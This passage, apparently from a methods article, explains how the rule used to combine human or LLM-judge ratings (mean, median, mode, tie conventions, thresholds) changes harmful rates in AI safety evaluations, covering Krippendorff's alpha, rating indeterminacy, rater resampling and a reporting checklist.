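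A correlation is also unaffected by a constant gap between the judges' ratings and people's. Across the 20 points, people's ratings averaged 1.49, while the three judges averaged 1.51 (GPT-5 Nano), 1.26 (Gemini-2.5 Pro) and 1.22 (Qwen2.5-VL-72B). Qwen had both the highest correlation and the largest gap, which would matter to anyone who applied a threshold to its ratings. Since two of the three judges gave lower average ratings than people, a median might well have been too low as well. The mean may therefore be the better rule for this panel, but only the ratings of individual outputs could confirm this or rule it out.

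### When several ratings are defensible

One problem with trusted labels is that a rater may consider more than one rating correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when the instructions force such raters to choose one.

Suppose all five raters think an output could reasonably be a 3 or a 4. Every aggregation rule will class the item as harmless if they all choose 3 and harmful if they all choose 4. Their opinions are the same in both cases, and no rule can recover them from the ratings. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that the ratings people find defensible can be inferred from single choices only if raters are told what to do when more than one rating fits.

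Their alternative is to let raters select every rating they find reasonable. The evaluator then calculates the share of raters who selected each rating, and can call an output toxic if, say, at least 30% selected "toxic". This leaves the decision about borderline cases to whoever uses the results.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. For each measure of agreement with people, they picked the judge model that scored best, then checked how well it filtered outputs or estimated how common a property was. Judges chosen by standard measures based on single choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using sets of defensible ratings. In an earlier version of the paper, the standard approach ranked the best of eight judge models for toxicity second to last.

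Measures that reduced each panel to its most common rating did worse than the best measure that kept the full distribution of single choices. That measure did nearly as well as the new method when fewer than roughly 20% to 30% of the people who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one.

These results depend on an assumption about how often people would have accepted another rating. The human datasets contained only single choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated this rate, using a range based on the judge models' behaviour. The 31% loss is therefore plausible, but it wasn't observed in real sets of human ratings. The study also didn't compare the median with the mean. It is evidence against using the mode as the ground truth for testing judges, and it supports telling raters what to do when two levels fit, which can be as simple as "If in doubt, give the higher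 level". For ratings that already exist, the researchers found that collecting both a single choice and all acceptable ratings on about 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

### What agreement between raters can show

Many evaluations report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of how far raters agree. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

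Here Dₒ is the disagreement among ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were distributed among the items at random. The formula gives 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It allows for missing ratings but excludes any item with only one rating, because there is no second rating to compare.

The result depends on how the formula measures distance between ratings. At the nominal level, any two different ratings are equally far apart. At the interval level, the distance is the difference between their numbers. The ordinal level suits harm scales better because it uses only the order of the categories and how often raters chose them. The ordinal distance between two categories is the number of ratings from one to the other, including both, minus half the ratings in those two categories. The formula then squares this distance.

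The thirty ratings of the six items are eight 1s, two 2s, three 3s, nine 4s and eight 5s. The ordinal distance from 1 to 2 is therefore 10 − 5 = 5, and the distance from 4 to 5 is 17 − 8.5 = 8.5. Ordinal alpha for the six items is 0.07, barely better than chance, which is expected because the items were invented to split their raters. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes Krippendorff's customary standard of at least 0.800, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

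A reader needs to know which level of measurement an evaluator used. In one of Krippendorff's examples, the same ratings have an alpha of 0.743 at the nominal level, 0.815 at the ordinal level and 0.849 at the interval level, so they miss the 0.800 standard only at the nominal level. Inspect's function uses the nominal level by default.

High agreement doesn't show that the ratings are correct. If item A's lone 5 became a 1, ordinal alpha for the six items would rise from 0.07 to 0.30. If that 5 was the only correct rating of a dangerous output, the panel would look more reliable after losing it. In *UniSAFE*, Gemini and Qwen agreed more closely than any other pair of judges, with a correlation of 0.989, and they were the two that rated risk lower than people did.

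Disagreement among judges is a good reason to look at an item again, whatever rule produced its score. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether AI agents act with awareness of risk, compared judge models with reference labels on 243 samples. Individual judges matched the reference labels on 63.0% to 74.1% of all samples, but on only 44.3% to 60.7% of the 140 samples where the panel of five reached a majority without being unanimous.

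### Recomputing the headline result

An evaluator who has stored the ratings can apply other rules to them in minutes. The table shows the results for the six items, with a threshold of 4.

| Rule | Harmful items | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | E, F | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Mode, ties settled low | C, F | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Mode, ties settled high | C, D, E, F | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Median | C, D, E, F | 4 of 6 (67%) |
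| Strict majority | C, F | 2 of 3 scored items (67%) |
| Fourth-lowest rating | B, C, D, E, F | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Maximum | All six | 6 of 6 (100%) |

The whole difference between the median and the mean comes from C and D, which have medians of 4 and means of 3.2. D and E have tied modes, so changing the tie convention affects both in the same way. B is classed as harmful if two high ratings are enough, and A only if one is enough.

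Two methods can give the same rate but class different items as harmful. The mean and the mode with ties settled low both give 33%, but F is the only item that both class as harmful. Strict majority and the median both give 67%, but strict majority leaves three items unscored, so its rate is two items out of three and the median's is four out of six. An evaluator should compare the lists of items as well as the rates.

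Published results can be just as sensitive. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two judge models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to assess whether AI agents had caused harm in simulated tasks. The table shows the percentage of 250 scenarios that counted as harmful for each agent.

| Model under test | Claude Opus 5 alone | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | Both judges | Either judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
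| GLM-5.2 | 52.8% | 39.6% | 31.6% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.0% | 23.6% | 19.6% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.8% | 22.4% | 18.0% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.4% | 19.6% | 7.6% | 28.4% |

Jung and colleagues required both judges to agree for their main results, so they report 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If one judge's yes had been enough, the figure would have been 50.0%. With two yes-or-no verdicts, the first rule takes the lower median and the second takes the upper median. The mean would give 34.8%. The rule for settling a one-to-one split can therefore change the figure by up to 30 percentage points.

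The four models rank in the same order in every column, so the ranking is far more trustworthy than any of the rates. The gaps between models are less stable. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are 1.6 points apart if both judges must agree and 16.8 points apart if one judge is enough.

The judges differed most over GPT-5.6 Sol, which the GPT-5.6 Sol judge flagged about half as often as Claude Opus 5 did. Claude Opus 4.8 is the only model that Claude Opus 5 flagged less often than the other judge did. Favouritism would produce this pattern, but four models are too few to establish it. Requiring both judges to agree on a flag amplifies any such bias, because one lenient judge can clear a scenario alone. As Jung and colleagues say, these comparisons measure sensitivity, not accuracy, so the table can't show which rate is closest to the truth.

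The scoring method can even change the direction of a result. *Safety Direction Adapter* reports the effect of its safety patch under a majority vote of three judges. The judges were unanimous on only 22.4% of 275,966 judged rows. For some small models, scoring the same responses with one judge alone can turn an apparent safety gain into a loss, or the reverse. The paper therefore treats its effect sizes as rough indications.

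### Resampling raters as well as items

An ordinary confidence interval for a harmful rate reflects how the result might vary with different items, but it treats the panel as fixed, even though different raters could also have changed the result. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in language teaching, differences in how severe the raters were accounted for 27% to 33% of the variation in people's ratings of the test items.

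*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) describes a bootstrap that accounts for chance in the selection of both items and raters. It applies when every rater has rated every item. The evaluator draws items at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then draws raters in the same way. The evaluator then calculates the harmful rate from the selected raters' ratings of the selected items. After repeating this a few thousand times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval.

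If each item had its own raters, the evaluator can redraw the ratings separately for each item. Doing this for the six examples while keeping the items fixed shows how much the result depends on the raters alone. Under the median, between two and five of the six items (33% to 83%) are harmful in 97% of draws. The average is 3.4 items, below the original four, because C, D and E each reach the threshold by a single vote.

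To compare two rules, the evaluator should apply both to the same random draws of items and record the difference for each draw. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) does this with 253 items, using the same draws for every model and aggregation measure. If each rule had its own draws, the measured difference would also include chance differences between the sets of items.

Resampling works poorly with three judge models, since one draw in nine would consist of the same judge three times. Reporting each judge's result separately, as Jung and colleagues did, is more informative, as is leaving out one judge at a time. Resampling also cannot reveal a bias that all the raters share. Inspect's built-in bootstrap normally works on scores that Inspect has already combined, so an evaluator who wants to resample raters has to use the stored ratings.

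### A reporting checklist

A report that combines ratings should state:

- how many raters of what kind rated each item, and how many ratings were missing;
- the exact rule, including whether "majority" means the most common rating or more than half of the panel;
- the threshold, and whether the evaluator rounded scores before applying it;
- the tie convention, how many items it settled, and how many items received no score;
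- which of these choices came before the results;
- missed harms and false alarms on trusted labels from outside the panel;
- the harmful rate under at least two other rules, with an interval that covers raters as well as items;
- where to find the individual ratings, if privacy and safety allow their release.

### Signs that the rule may have driven the result

Readers should be most suspicious of a difference between two models when changing the rule for combining ratings could plausibly shift the scores by more than that difference. A two-point gap means little if raters often disagree and the report gives results under only one rule.

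Another warning sign is an item count that is smaller in the results than in the description of the data. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a comparison of automated safety judges, collected verdicts from seven judges and kept only the responses that none of them or at least five of them called harmful. This is a reasonable way to get clean labels, but it removes the hardest cases, so accuracy on the rest will be higher than it would be in use. The rule is also stricter for safe responses, which need a unanimous verdict, than for harmful ones, which can have up to two dissenting votes. A similar rule for five raters, keeping items with no high ratings or at least four, would leave only item F and a harmful rate of 100%.

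Panels of two or four deserve a closer look because they can split evenly, and the report may not say how it handled ties. A threshold such as 3.5 on a whole-number scale also deserves one, because it suggests that someone rounded a mean or adjusted the cut-off after seeing the scores. A report may also defend its harmful rate only with a high correlation between judges and people, but judges that rate every output one level too low can correlate perfectly with people and still miss every harm at the threshold level.
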